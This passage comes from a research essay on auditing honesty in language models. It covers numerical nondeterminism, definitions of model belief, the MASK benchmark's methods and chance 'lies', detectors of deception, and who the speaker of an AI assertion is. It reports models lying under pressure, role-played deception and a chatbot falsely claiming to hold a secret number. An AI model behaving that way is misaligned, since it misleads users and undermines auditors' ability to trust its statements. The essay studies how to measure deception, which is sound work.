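or 9.1 points, which is the most that independent changes can produce. The 9.15 is itself uncertain by about 2 points, because it comes from only 12 runs. It suggests that changing the hardware reshuffled this model's answers about as thoroughly as drawing new random samples would have done.

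On MATH500, more than 90% of the same model's BF16 answers diverged at some point, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Its accuracy varied by only about one point, because many of the diverging answers reached the same result and the other changes partly cancelled out. An honesty test of similar size should be about as stable. The test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 has 904 prompts. Even if rounding gave each prompt an independent 50% chance of producing a lie on every run, the standard deviation of the lie rate would be 1.7 points.

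Yuan and colleagues repeated the tests with random sampling at a temperature of 0.7. For the model whose AIME'24 score had a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the standard deviation across six configurations fell to 1.7 points with 16 draws per question and 0.4 with 64. Ordinary sampling error is probably the main cause of the remaining variation on AIME'24. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of it to limited precision, but that is doubtful because the standard deviations were still 1.2 and 0.7 points in FP32, where rounding has almost no effect. On MATH500, all four models varied more in BF16 than in FP32, but never by more than about 0.6 points.

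### When this matters to an honesty audit

Rounding matters most when someone tries to replay a particular answer. Suppose an auditor publishes a transcript in which a model lies at temperature zero, and the developer runs the same prompt and gets a truthful answer. Rounding can cause this even if the auditor made no mistake and the developer didn't change the model. In that case, the model gave nearly equal probability to two tokens at the point where the runs split, so users who get sampled answers would often see either path. The lie is real, but the model won't always give it in response to that prompt.

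An auditor should therefore save the full transcript and the software details rather than rely on generating the text again. Anyone with the model's weights can feed the saved answer back into the model and check the probability of each token. This shows whether the model could plausibly have written the answer, even if later runs don't reproduce it.

For the same reason, one greedy answer is weaker evidence than it seems. A reasoning model that answered truthfully could have lied if the server had been busier, particularly if its reasoning contained several points where the top two tokens were almost equally likely.

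Comparisons between two versions of a model need a control. If 6% of verdicts change after an update, the auditor needs to know how many would have changed without the update. Running the old version twice under ordinary serving conditions can show this. Young's comparison of greedy answers with and without a hint needs a similar control, because rounding alone can change an answer, particularly in reasoning models like the ones Young tested.

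The judge's verdicts can also vary at temperature zero. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero reduced the flip rate from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini. The remaining flips may come from numerical variation in the service, according to the paper. An auditor who grades the same saved answers twice can therefore get different lie rates, even with the judge at temperature zero.

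Rounding has much less effect on a lie rate estimated from many random draws. It raises the probability of a lie on some prompts and lowers it on others, and these changes are usually small compared with sampling error. With 1,000 independent draws and a lie rate of 30%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points.

The exception is a serving condition that consistently raises or lowers the rate of lying. An auditor who sends one prompt 1,000 times to an otherwise idle server may get the same rounding every time. If that rounding raises the probability of a lie from 27% to 29%, more draws will only make the estimate of 29% more precise. Using many different prompts helps, because there is no obvious reason for rounding to make lies more likely on all of them. More prompts wouldn't help if the service used a compressed version of the model during the audit and the full version at other times,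 since compression could make the model consistently more or less honest.

### Experiments on batching and refusals

No published experiment appears to have tested whether batch size changes how often a model lies. The closest evidence is on refusals of harmful requests and comes from Kadadekar's *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026). The first experiment gave three small models the same prompts under different batch conditions, always with greedy decoding. Automated labels changed on 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of the prompts that tested ability.

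Kadadekar read 63 of the answers whose labels had changed and found a real change in behaviour in only 17. In the rest, the scoring program had reacted to things like a reworded refusal. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, although it depends on one reviewer's judgement.

An honesty auditor would want to know whether the changes favour one side. In a larger experiment with 15 models, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed the other way, a tiny difference in a data set of 127,224 records. In a third experiment, which varied the other prompts in the batch, 28 of 31 changes were towards compliance. Since the two experiments leaned in opposite directions and the numbers were small, there is little reason to expect a general shift. However, the third experiment could only have detected an overall effect of 4.7 points or more, and Kadadekar could confirm that the prompts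 had shared a batch in only 22% of cases.

Kadadekar also checked the cause by rerunning 55 answers whose labels had changed. Of these labels, 22 changed again with the standard software, but none changed with batch-invariant kernels, which produced identical texts.

These results come mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the rate ranged from zero to 2.4% across models. The models whose wording changed most under batching also changed their refusals most. The effect on lying could be larger in reasoning models, since their long answers diverge more often. Kadadekar included questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, but used them to measure ability. A changed answer to one of these questions could be a change in accuracy without any lie.

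### The dispute over deterministic serving

Operators can remove the variation by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab did this partly by splitting long sums into pieces of fixed size. A sum with 1,000 terms always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, where ordinary software might sometimes use four pieces of 250 and sometimes two of 500.

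This makes the model slower. In the company's test with Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. The developers of SGLang, a program for running models, reduced the overhead to about 34% in a later version, according to Hatta's *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Running everything in FP32 is another option, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16.

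Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to make the model itself less sensitive by training it to leave wider gaps between its top two tokens. On school mathematics problems, the share of answers that diverged fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. An auditor couldn't use this method to check an existing model, because the training produces a different one.

Hatta argues for determinism by comparison with reproducible builds in open-source software, where anyone can compile the published source code and check that the result matches the distributed program bit for bit. Hatta wants independent organisations to do the same with AI models, at least by rerunning them and publishing digital fingerprints of the outputs. In an honesty audit, a developer couldn't dismiss a lie in a transcript as a fabrication if a third party could reproduce it exactly. But the third party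 would need the same type of GPU and the same software versions, because batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee identical results across different hardware.

*Stochastic CHAOS* argues against relying on a single repeatable answer because it doesn't show the other answers a model could give. The paper objects to greedy safety tests for the same reason. In one of its tables, Llama 3.1 8B gives a harmful answer to 6% of attack prompts under greedy decoding, but gives at least one harmful answer in eight random draws to 32% of them. The table's caption refers to "our simulations", so these figures are better read as an illustration than as a measurement. Even if greedy decoding were no safer than sampling, comparing one answer with the worst of eight would show a gap.

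The objection applies to greedy decoding but not to batch-invariant kernels, although the paper treats the two as nearly the same. Deterministic software can still sample at a temperature of 1, so an auditor could run a prompt with 1,000 different seeds, see the range of answers, and later reproduce any of them from its seed. The paper accepts that exact repeatability is valuable for debugging, testing software updates and some audits. It also distinguishes repeatable text from a repeatable distribution of answers. An honesty audit needs repeatable text to check a disputed transcript, but only a repeatable distribution to measure a lie rate.

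However, if the public service uses ordinary kernels, an audit run entirely on deterministic software tests slightly different arithmetic from what users get. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the same software and batch settings as the deployed service, and the same reasoning applies to lie rates. The auditor could then use a deterministic copy to investigate individual lies.

Outside auditors of commercial models mostly can't choose to run them deterministically. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, hosted interfaces don't guarantee deterministic output. To reproduce a sampled answer exactly, an auditor would need the developer to record the seed and rerun the prompt on its own deterministic system.

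## What a model believes when its answers vary

A lie contradicts what the speaker believes, so an auditor needs to know what a model believes before counting its lies. Suppose an auditor asks a yes-or-no question many times, with nothing in the prompt to encourage a lie, and the model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" the rest. The model might believe the answer is yes, or it might be 80% confident that it is. It might also have a settled belief but express it unreliably, or have no belief about the answer. The auditor's choice among these interpretations determines which answers can count as lies.

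### Belief as the consistent answer

Ren and colleagues count a model's consistent neutral answer as its belief only if it also agrees with the model's answers to related questions. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also send a traveller to Paris when asked for directions to the French capital.

The MASK benchmark checks for consistency by asking the same question three times. A model that answers "yes" 80% of the time will give three "yes" answers in 51.2% of these checks, three "no" answers in 0.8%, and mixed answers in the other 48%. Two auditors could therefore test the same model on the same question, and one could record a belief while the other records none.

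An auditor can avoid this by setting a threshold for the underlying frequency, such as the same answer in 95% of draws, and treating the three repeats as a rough test of whether the model meets it. By that standard, the model that gives the same answer in 80% of draws has no belief, but it still passes the test about half the time. A model at exactly 95% passes 86% of the time.

### Belief as a degree of confidence

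Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence. The simplest way to measure a language model's credence is to take the probability of the word "Yes" after a neutral question. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) calls this the simple bridge principle and objects that it ignores other ways of agreeing. Suppose the model begins its answer with "Yes" 60% of the time, "Correct" 12%, "No" 18% and something noncommittal 10%. The simple principle gives a credence of 60%. A normalised version divides the total probability of affirmative openings by the total probability of affirmative and negative ones, which gives 0.72/0.90, or 80%.

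Even the normalised figure depends on the temperature. The 80% model answers "yes" 94% of the time at T = 0.5 and 67% at T = 2, but changing a setting shouldn't change what the model believes. An auditor could use T = 1, where the software uses the model's own probabilities, but these are still probabilities of words. *Are language models rational?* (2024) accepts that the probability of a "yes" is naturally associated with how strongly a model believes something, but does not treat the two as the same.

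People don't usually express how confident they are by varying their answers. Someone who is 80% sure a shop is open will say "probably" or "yes" each time you ask, and won't answer "no" one time in five.

How often a model gives an answer can indicate how confident it is, though. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* tested eleven models on nine sets of reasoning problems and found that agreement among sampled answers gave better-calibrated confidence than existing methods. The relationship between agreement and accuracy was weaker in models trained to follow instructions, which include nearly every model the public uses. Semantic entropy, a measure used to detect invented facts, also relies on agreement among sampled answers.

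Auditors can also ask a model directly for a probability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred each model's underlying belief about each case from many of its answers, then measured how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability could recover. For the best models, it recovered over 90%. For weak models, it recovered much less, and their inferred beliefs were also less related to how they acted.

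Lies are harder to define when a model has degrees of confidence, because answering "no" doesn't contradict 80% confidence in "yes" the way it contradicts a firm belief in "yes". If an auditor counted a model as lying whenever it asserted something it considered less likely than not, every "no" from the 80% confident model would count as a lie, including those it gave to neutral questions where it had nothing to gain by lying.

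### Belief as an internal state

Researchers with access to a model's internals can train a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers the model computes while processing a sentence to predict whether the model treats the sentence as true.

Probing is especially attractive when answers vary, because a probe that reads the model at the end of the question gives one result for all the draws. Apart from rounding, the model processes the same question identically every time, and the software picks the first word of the answer only afterwards. If the probe clearly indicates "true", the 20% of "no" answers look like mistakes in expressing what the model believes. If it gives a middling value, the model may really be uncertain. This advantage is smaller for reasoning models, because their internal state just before the answer depends on the reasoning they wrote, which can vary between draws.

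Early probes were poor at identifying what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a published method on LLaMA 30B, an early open-weight model. Their best probe judged scientific statements with 83% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 41%, worse than guessing, when they added "not" to the statements. Training on other negated sentences raised it only to 53%.

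They also tested contrast-consistent search, which needs no labelled truths. It looks for a pattern that gives a sentence and its negation probabilities adding up to one. Its accuracy was only 50% to 57%, because the probes had mostly learned to recognise the word "not". Even a version that worked would help little with the 80% model, because the probe's training pushes every result towards 0 or 1 by penalising values in between.

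Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better training data can't fully solve the problem. Researchers can only train a probe on sentences whose truth they know, and such sentences hardly separate "true" from "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". A probe may also extract information that the model doesn't use. They compare this to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can make good forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts.

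Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turned these objections into four requirements:

- Accuracy: the representation is mostly correct on matters the model should know.
- Coherence: it respects logic and doesn't change when someone rephrases the sentence.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding it works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it when producing answers.

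Newer results are more encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four requirements and found strong accuracy in large models. Shifting a model's internal state along the probe's direction reliably changed its behaviour, which supports the use requirement, and probes trained on varied data worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate, which is a serious limitation for an auditor interpreting a middling value, because rewording the question could change that value.

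### The case for no belief

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a language model could have beliefs even if all it does is predict the next word. They say critics who deny this confuse a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans still keep track of many truths because doing so helps them reproduce. Keeping track of truths could similarly help a model predict text, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does so. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the critics' argument.

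A narrower view is that the model has beliefs, but none about this question. This is plausible for the 80% model, and if so, neither of its answers can be a lie. But a model could then avoid being counted as lying by answering inconsistently.

One way to choose between these views is to check whether the belief explains anything besides the answer itself. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) say in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a system has a belief to the extent that assuming the belief lets us predict its behaviour. If a model that answers "yes" 80% of the time always acts as if the answer were yes when it writes code or makes plans, "it believes yes" is a useful description despite the occasional "no". If its actions also split 80 to 20, the description adds nothing to the percentage. But a chatbot does little except talk, so when two of its statements conflict,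 there may be no other behaviour to show which one it believes.

For an audit, the most practical definition of a model's belief is still the answer it gives consistently, because this definition works on commercial models whose internals outsiders can't probe. The auditor should report how consistent the answer was, since a later contradiction supports a different conclusion if the answer appeared in 80% of samples than if it appeared in all of them.

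### How MASK measures belief

MASK has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public and 500 are held back to check whether models have overfitted to the public ones. Some examples concern widely known facts. Others ask the model to defend an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a misleading draft or write disinformation. In one large group, the model has a reason to hide a fact that the system prompt itself supplies.

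Inspect Evals' *MASK*, an implementation from the UK AI Security Institute's collection of tests, includes an example about a man who submitted fraudulent ballot requests. The neutral version asks whether he did it and invites the model to reason before answering yes or no. In the pressured version, the model plays his communications officer, must protect his reputation "by any means necessary", and must answer in one word.

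For yes-or-no propositions, the model gets the two indirect questions only if its three direct answers agree. A conflict at either stage leads to "no belief". The program allows a 5% tolerance when it compares numbers.

Some examples skip parts of this procedure. In 274 of the 1,000 public examples, the system prompt supplies the fact, so the model gets no neutral questions and is assumed to believe what it was told. Another 96 involve statistics and, according to Inspect Evals' *Appendix*, have no indirect consistency checks.

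The "no belief" category also affects the score, because an example without a belief can't produce a lie. The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*, warns that unclear beliefs therefore raise a model's honesty score. Until March 2026, Inspect Evals was too strict and recorded "no belief" where the original procedure would not have. Its 2025 run gave GPT-4.1 an honesty score of 57.9%, against 51.1% on the leaderboard. The stricter rule would raise the score, but the examples also differed, since Inspect Evals used only 300 and the leaderboard uses the private set.

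Researchers also use "honesty" for both the share of examples on which a model is plainly honest and the share on which it doesn't lie. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, adjusted the internal activity of small models and raised the honesty of Llama 3.1 8B from 20.8% to 38.0%. Their starting figure is close to the 18.8% of examples on which Ren and colleagues found this model plainly honest, and far from the 76.5% on which it didn't lie. On most examples, the model had evaded the question or had no consistent belief. An adjustment that made its neutral answers steadier could therefore raise the share of plainly honest examples without preventing any lies.

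### What the validation figures show

In one of two validations of MASK, Ren and colleagues' hand labels agreed with the automated verdicts 86.4% of the time, with a margin of error of about 5 points. But the human labellers only checked how the judge had read each answer, then applied the same comparison rule. If a model contradicted itself by chance, they would have counted that as a lie too.

The second check used GPT-4o's own reports. After each pressured answer, the researchers sent a follow-up that removed the pressure and essentially asked whether the answer had been true. Excluding evasions, these reports agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. About two-thirds of the non-evasive answers were labeled lies, so a model that always said it had lied would have agreed 67% of the time. GPT-4o did clearly better than that, but this check can't distinguish lies from chance errors.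 If the 80% model said "no" by chance, it would probably say that answer was false when asked again, because it usually answers "yes".

### Scores since 2025

The first MASK scores are now mainly of historical interest. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to lie more, with a rank correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty. The correlation weakened when Ren and colleagues excluded examples in which a model had no belief, which suggests that some small models looked honest partly because they had no stable answer to contradict. Scale Labs later recorded scores up to 96%, and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning reached 95.3%.

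*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* (2026) previews seven new runs without giving scores. Most of the models fall on or below the old trend line, and two are much more honest than it predicts. *Lies We Can See* (2026) retested 12 models that can process images. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on MASK but were only about average at winning a game as the impostor. Twelve models are too few to establish much. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues significantly raised MASK scores by adjusting a model's internal activity.

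### Lies produced by chance

Suppose now that pressure has no effect at all, so the 80% model answers "yes" in 80% of pressured draws too. Its three neutral answers agree 52% of the time. The next answer contradicts them if three "yes" answers precede a "no" or three "no" answers precede a "yes", which happens with probability

0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.109

Dividing by 0.52 gives 21%, so about one in five beliefs that pass the filter will lead to a "lie" that pressure did not cause. The table gives the results for other frequencies.

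| Frequency of the usual answer | Three neutral answers agree | Contradictions among those | "Lies" as a share of all cases | Same, with one neutral answer and no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 70% | 37% | 33% | 12.2% | 42% |
| 80% | 52% | 21% | 10.9% | 32% |
| 90% | 73% | 10% | 7.4% | 18% |
| 99% | 97% | 1% | 1.0% | 2% |

The filter helps because settled propositions pass it more often than unsettled ones. Suppose that, of 1,000 propositions, 700 always get the same answer and 300 get their usual answer 80% of the time. With one neutral answer each, chance produces 96 "lies". If the filter requires three matching neutral answers, all 700 settled propositions pass but only 156 of the unsettled ones do, and the number of chance "lies" falls to about 33.

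Adding more repeats to the filter can't remove the remaining chance "lies". A model that says "yes" 80% of the time still has a 20% chance of saying "no" on the next draw, however many times it has already said "yes". If the two indirect questions work like two further draws, the share of unsettled propositions that pass falls from 52% to 33%, but 20% of those that pass still produce a "lie". In the example, that leaves about 20 chance "lies" in 1,000.

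This also limits how much chance can explain. For a yes-or-no question with three neutral repeats, chance can produce a "lie" in at most 12.5% of cases if the draws are independent and pressure has no effect. With all five checks, the limit is about 7%. Chance therefore can't explain Grok 2's lie rate of 63%, or most of the other rates from 2025.

The version of MASK that runs each pressured prompt ten times, and counts a lie if any run contains one, is much less protected against mistaking random variation for lying. If the 80% model passes the three-repeat filter, there is an 89% chance that at least one of its ten later answers contradicts the recorded belief. Even a model that gives the same answer 95% of the time would be counted as lying on 40% of the examples that pass.

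### A neutral control

An auditor can measure the chance rate directly by asking the neutral question once more in a new conversation and scoring the answer as if it were the pressured one, with the same filter, judge and comparison. Any "lie" found this way is a false alarm, because the prompt did not pressure the model to lie.

Call the frequency of the model's usual answer p under neutral conditions and q under pressure. When the filter has recorded that answer as the belief, and assuming every answer is a plain yes or no, the expected rates are:

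- contradictions under pressure: 1 − q
- contradictions in the control: 1 − p
- difference: p − q

The difference between the two rates is how far pressure moved the model from its usual answer. If pressure has no effect, the rates are equal on average whatever the mix of settled and unsettled propositions, so the auditor doesn't need to know p for any of them. The published MASK procedure doesn't include this control, which would add one answer to the six that a typical yes-or-no example already needs.

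Suppose an audit of 1,000 propositions finds a lie rate of 5% and the control gives 2%. The 3-point difference is more than three times its standard error of about 0.8 points, so pressure very probably had an effect. But chance may have produced 20 of the 50 recorded lies, and the auditor can't tell from the control which ones. To find out whether chance produced a particular lie, the auditor would have to sample that example again.

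If pressure makes a model evade half the questions, it also removes about half of the chance contradictions, so the lie rate can fall below the control rate even if the model sometimes lies. The auditor should therefore also compare the number of evasions, and calculate both rates using only the answers that state a value.

The control should also match the pressured prompt in format. In the ballot example, the model may reason before its neutral answer but must answer the pressured prompt in one word. Some models make more mistakes without reasoning, and those mistakes would look like lies. In a second control, the auditor could ask the neutral question and require a one-word answer. This control should use the judge instructions for pressured answers, because MASK words them differently from those for neutral answers.

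### When the prompt changes the belief

A difference between the two rates shows that the pressured prompt changed the model's answers, but not that the model lied, because the prompt may have changed what the model believes.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model. Gemini then kept saying it was Qwen, and stopped only when they presented convincing evidence or used prompts resembling jailbreaks. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself. An auditor who compared Gemini's claim to be Qwen with its answer in a neutral conversation would have recorded the claim as a lie.

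Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by excluding prompts that claim to offer new evidence. Smith and colleagues criticize MASK for nearly the opposite reason, that models may not believe its scenarios at all. In one scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who guards a secure facility and has to answer the US president's questions about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and the adrenaline in its veins. When Smith and colleagues asked models whether such system prompts were likely in real use, the larger and newer models mostly judged them much less plausible than prompts from real users. They acknowledge that the question may have been leading. Still, if a model takes the exchange for fiction, it's unclear whether the auditor should compare its statement with the model's own belief or with the character's.

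The same uncertainty affects tools for detecting deception. To test such a tool, developers need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and Smith and colleagues argue that developers don't have enough of them. Labels still usually come from comparing answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains lie detectors on a collection that labels a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. If "otherwise" means a single earlier answer, some of those labels will be wrong by chance, and the detector will learn from them.

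A model's written reasoning can supply better labels when it states an intention to deceive, but not when the model deceives without writing it down. Researchers can also train a model to hold a known belief and deny it, but must then verify that the training worked. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 such models and verified their hidden beliefs in their reasoning and on new tasks. The paper reports that most earlier models of this kind failed to meet that standard.

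Cooney tested four detectors. On 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, where a prompt induced the lies, all four tended to work better on more capable models. On the 13 specially trained models, the detectors that used internal activity or token probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the reasoning still achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were visible there. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, so an auditor can't yet use one to determine what the 80% model believes.

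### Stronger models and familiar facts

Defenders of MASK can reply that strong models rarely behave like the 80% model. Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often, and their ten-run results fit this pattern. Running each pressured prompt ten times raised the lie rate of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, from 13.1% to 35.8%, but raised Grok 2's only from 63.0% to 71.2%. Grok 2's rate had less room to rise, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates how much steadier Grok 2 was.

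The reply works well for facts that appear often in training data. If a strong model gives the same answer 99% of the time, chance produces a "lie" on only 1% of examples. But a model's size doesn't guarantee this consistency. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* used multiple-choice questions on which every option was correct, to separate consistency from ability. Larger size alone didn't make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics did.

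The remaining noise also matters more as models become more honest. In the example with 300 unsettled propositions, the full set of checks still left chance "lies" on about 2% of all propositions. That hardly affects a lie rate of 45%, but it would be half of a 4% lie rate, roughly the rate of the best models on Scale Labs' leaderboard. A strong model would probably have fewer unsettled propositions on a test of familiar facts. It could have many more in an audit of what it did during a long task or why it made a decision, because it has no well-known fact to recall there.

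## What a model asserts when its answers vary

A lie requires a speaker and a belief, and it isn't obvious who the speaker is when a language model answers. Suppose a model tells one user that a product passed its safety test and tells another that it failed. The speaker could be the single answer, the character the model plays in one conversation, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and all conversations share), or the product a company sells. The two answers are one speaker contradicting itself if the speaker is the weights, but two speakers disagreeing if it is the character.

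### The case for judging each answer separately

An auditor who treats every draw as a possible lie relies on three premises:

- Each user receives one draw.
- That draw works as an assertion to that user.
- Its honesty depends on what the asserter believes.

If all three hold, a sampled answer is a lie to the user when it contradicts the asserter's belief and the asserter intends the user to accept it. It is still a lie to that user if other people get truthful answers.

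Most users do receive one draw. Some regenerate an answer they dislike, but few ask the same question ten times and compare.

The usual definition of lying also fits a single sampled answer. James Mahon's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), says that the speaker must, among other things, address the statement to another person. The definition does not require the speaker to repeat the lie or the listener to believe it.

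Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can assert anything. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) require that a speaker's outputs have the function of describing the world and that the people it deals with be able to sanction it. They argue that a model trained further to give correct answers may meet the first requirement, but that no current model meets the second, because a sanction has to be bad for whoever receives it. Their example, quoted by Williams and Bayne (2024) in *Chatting with Bots*, is a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. It recalibrates itself after enough presses, but it has nothing to lose, and Butlin and Viebahn find it implausible that it asserts anything.

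Williams and Bayne place chatbots between speakers who assert and things that don't, and call what they do proto-assertion. They use the same term for a toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks about her day. She is doing something close to asserting, with a partial grasp of the words and the rules. They extend the term to chatbots, which can defend, explain and retract their claims.

An audit can work even if a model's outputs fall short of full assertion. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers one reply to sceptics who doubt that models make assertions, which is to call the output "quasi-assertion" and point out that people may learn from it in the same way. Passengers go to the same gate whether a person or a computer makes the airport announcement. Similarly, a user who is falsely told that the product passed its test may buy it and get hurt, whether or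 not the model's statement counts as a full assertion.

The premise about belief is more open to dispute. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) define an AI lie as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. They leave out belief because it's unclear what many systems believe, and because the harm doesn't depend on it. Their more precise version depends on what the system would have said if the facts, or its knowledge of them, had been different. A lie would change with what benefits the speaker and hardly change with the facts. An auditor can't identify a lie under this definition from one draw, although one draw can still deceive someone.

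### Four candidates for the speaker

If an auditor treats each sampled answer as a separate speaker, that speaker has no beliefs, because it is only a piece of text. Unless the model's written reasoning reveals a belief, the auditor has to look for one outside the sampled text.

The character in a conversation is a better candidate. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to abstract models or hardware. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the lasting conversation partner an illusion, since data centres in different cities may process successive replies. He compares it to seeing a new doctor at each visit who has read a transcript of the last one. Keeling and Street (2026) reply in *What's it like to be a chat?* that two copies of a model would respond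 to the same transcript in the same way, unlike two doctors. They place the character in the exchange between user and model, so it can persist when the hardware changes.

If the character is the speaker, the auditor should establish the belief inside each conversation. Ren and colleagues compare a pressured answer with neutral answers from other conversations, which assumes that the characters share a belief. That assumption is reasonable for the capital of France but weaker when a system prompt gives the model a part to play, because models can simulate personas with widely differing beliefs (*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, 2026). The comparison could still work under one proposal in Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), which ties a mind to a persona of the model rather than to a conversation. The default assistant could then be the same speaker in conversations with many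 users.

A claim that a particular model lies is most naturally about its weights, because they produce every sampled answer. Beckmann and Butlin report three of Chalmers's objections to this view. He objects that a model in this sense is an abstract function, that it doesn't change during a conversation, and that its behaviour varies too much between contexts to fit one coherent character. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) also deny that the underlying model has beliefs or a true voice of its own, although they mainly describe models that haven't yet been trained as assistants.

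The weights are not a statement to anyone either. They may assign a 40% probability to a denial, but each user gets a denial or an admission. The weights can still tend to produce lies, much as a person can be prone to lying even while silent.

Sometimes the speaker is most clearly the product or the company behind it. Evans and colleagues imagine a spokesperson who sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false. The company has arguably lied, although the spokesperson hasn't. People can also lie through machines, as in Mahon's example of someone who enters false answers at a cash machine. A company that knows its product failed the test, and writes "it passed" into the system prompt, lies to every user who gets that answer. The company is also the only candidate that plainly meets Butlin and Viebahn's requirement about sanctions, because it loses customers when it loses credibility.

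This works less well when the model makes up the falsehood itself, because nobody at the company believed or disbelieved the claim. Williams and Bayne also object that ordinary chatbot conversations have no clear human speaker for the machine to represent. Evans and colleagues would hold the developer to a different standard, which covers careless falsehoods as well as lies. It forbids statements that an AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

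None of the four fits all the premises easily. For most audits, the most workable choice is to treat the character as the speaker of each answer and the weights as the source of the tendency. The auditor then judges each sampled answer separately and combines the verdicts afterwards. An auditor who judged only the most common answer would be judging a statement that many users never received.

Opposite answers to two users can also be deliberate. Shanahan and colleagues describe a model that plays a dishonest car dealer. Buyer A knows the car's mileage but not its age, and buyer B knows its age but not its mileage, so the dealer would lie to A about the age and to B about the mileage. Suppose an auditor plays both buyers, samples ten answers about the car's age in each conversation, and finds that the dealer misstates it nine times to A and never to B. The pooled rate is 45%, which looks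 like indecision. The separate rates, 90% and 0%, show that the dealer misstates the age only to the buyer who doesn't know it.

### The guessing game

Sometimes the model has no settled fact to be honest about. Shanahan and colleagues show this with the game of 20 Questions, in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it and then asks yes-or-no questions. A person would choose an object and stick to it, but the chatbot produces answers that fit its earlier ones. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits those answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits equally well, which couldn't happen if it had settled on one at the start.

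Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, proved a general version of this. Suppose the answers so far fit both a cat and a dog, and the user asks whether the animal barks. The correct answer depends on which animal the player has in mind. A chatbot whose only input is the visible conversation has the same text in both cases, so its probabilities of "yes" and "no" are the same, and choosing at random doesn't help. To commit to an object without revealing it, the chatbot needs somewhere private to write it down.

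Hidden reasoning can do this if the system keeps it from one turn to the next. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) report in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that many systems have discarded it after each reply, though newer Claude models keep it by default. In November 2026 they played five games in which ChatGPT Voice had to choose a five-digit number and score their guesses. In every game it claimed to have chosen a number and contradicted its own scores, first between the fourth and seventh turns. At the end it either named a number that conflicted with most of its scores or claimed to have forgotten the number.

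The model consistently claimed to have chosen a number, although the numbers varied. An auditor who checked only for consistency would have recorded that claim as a belief, even though the contradictory scores are strong evidence that the model had no fixed number. Kocakir and Ugurdag argue that an assistant without private storage should tell the user that it can't keep a secret. Whether the claim was a lie depends on what the model believes about its own memory, which the games don't measure.

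Consistent answers don't prove that a secret exists. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a number-guessing game in which the host had no number but always gave a score compatible with its earlier ones. Players needed 5.92 guesses on average, the same as against a host with a fixed number. When the simulated host instead chose its scores to prolong the game, the average rose to 8.37, and the host still never contradicted itself. To rule this out, they propose that software outside the model choose the number and publish a digital fingerprint of it before the first guess, so the player can check at the end that the number never changed.

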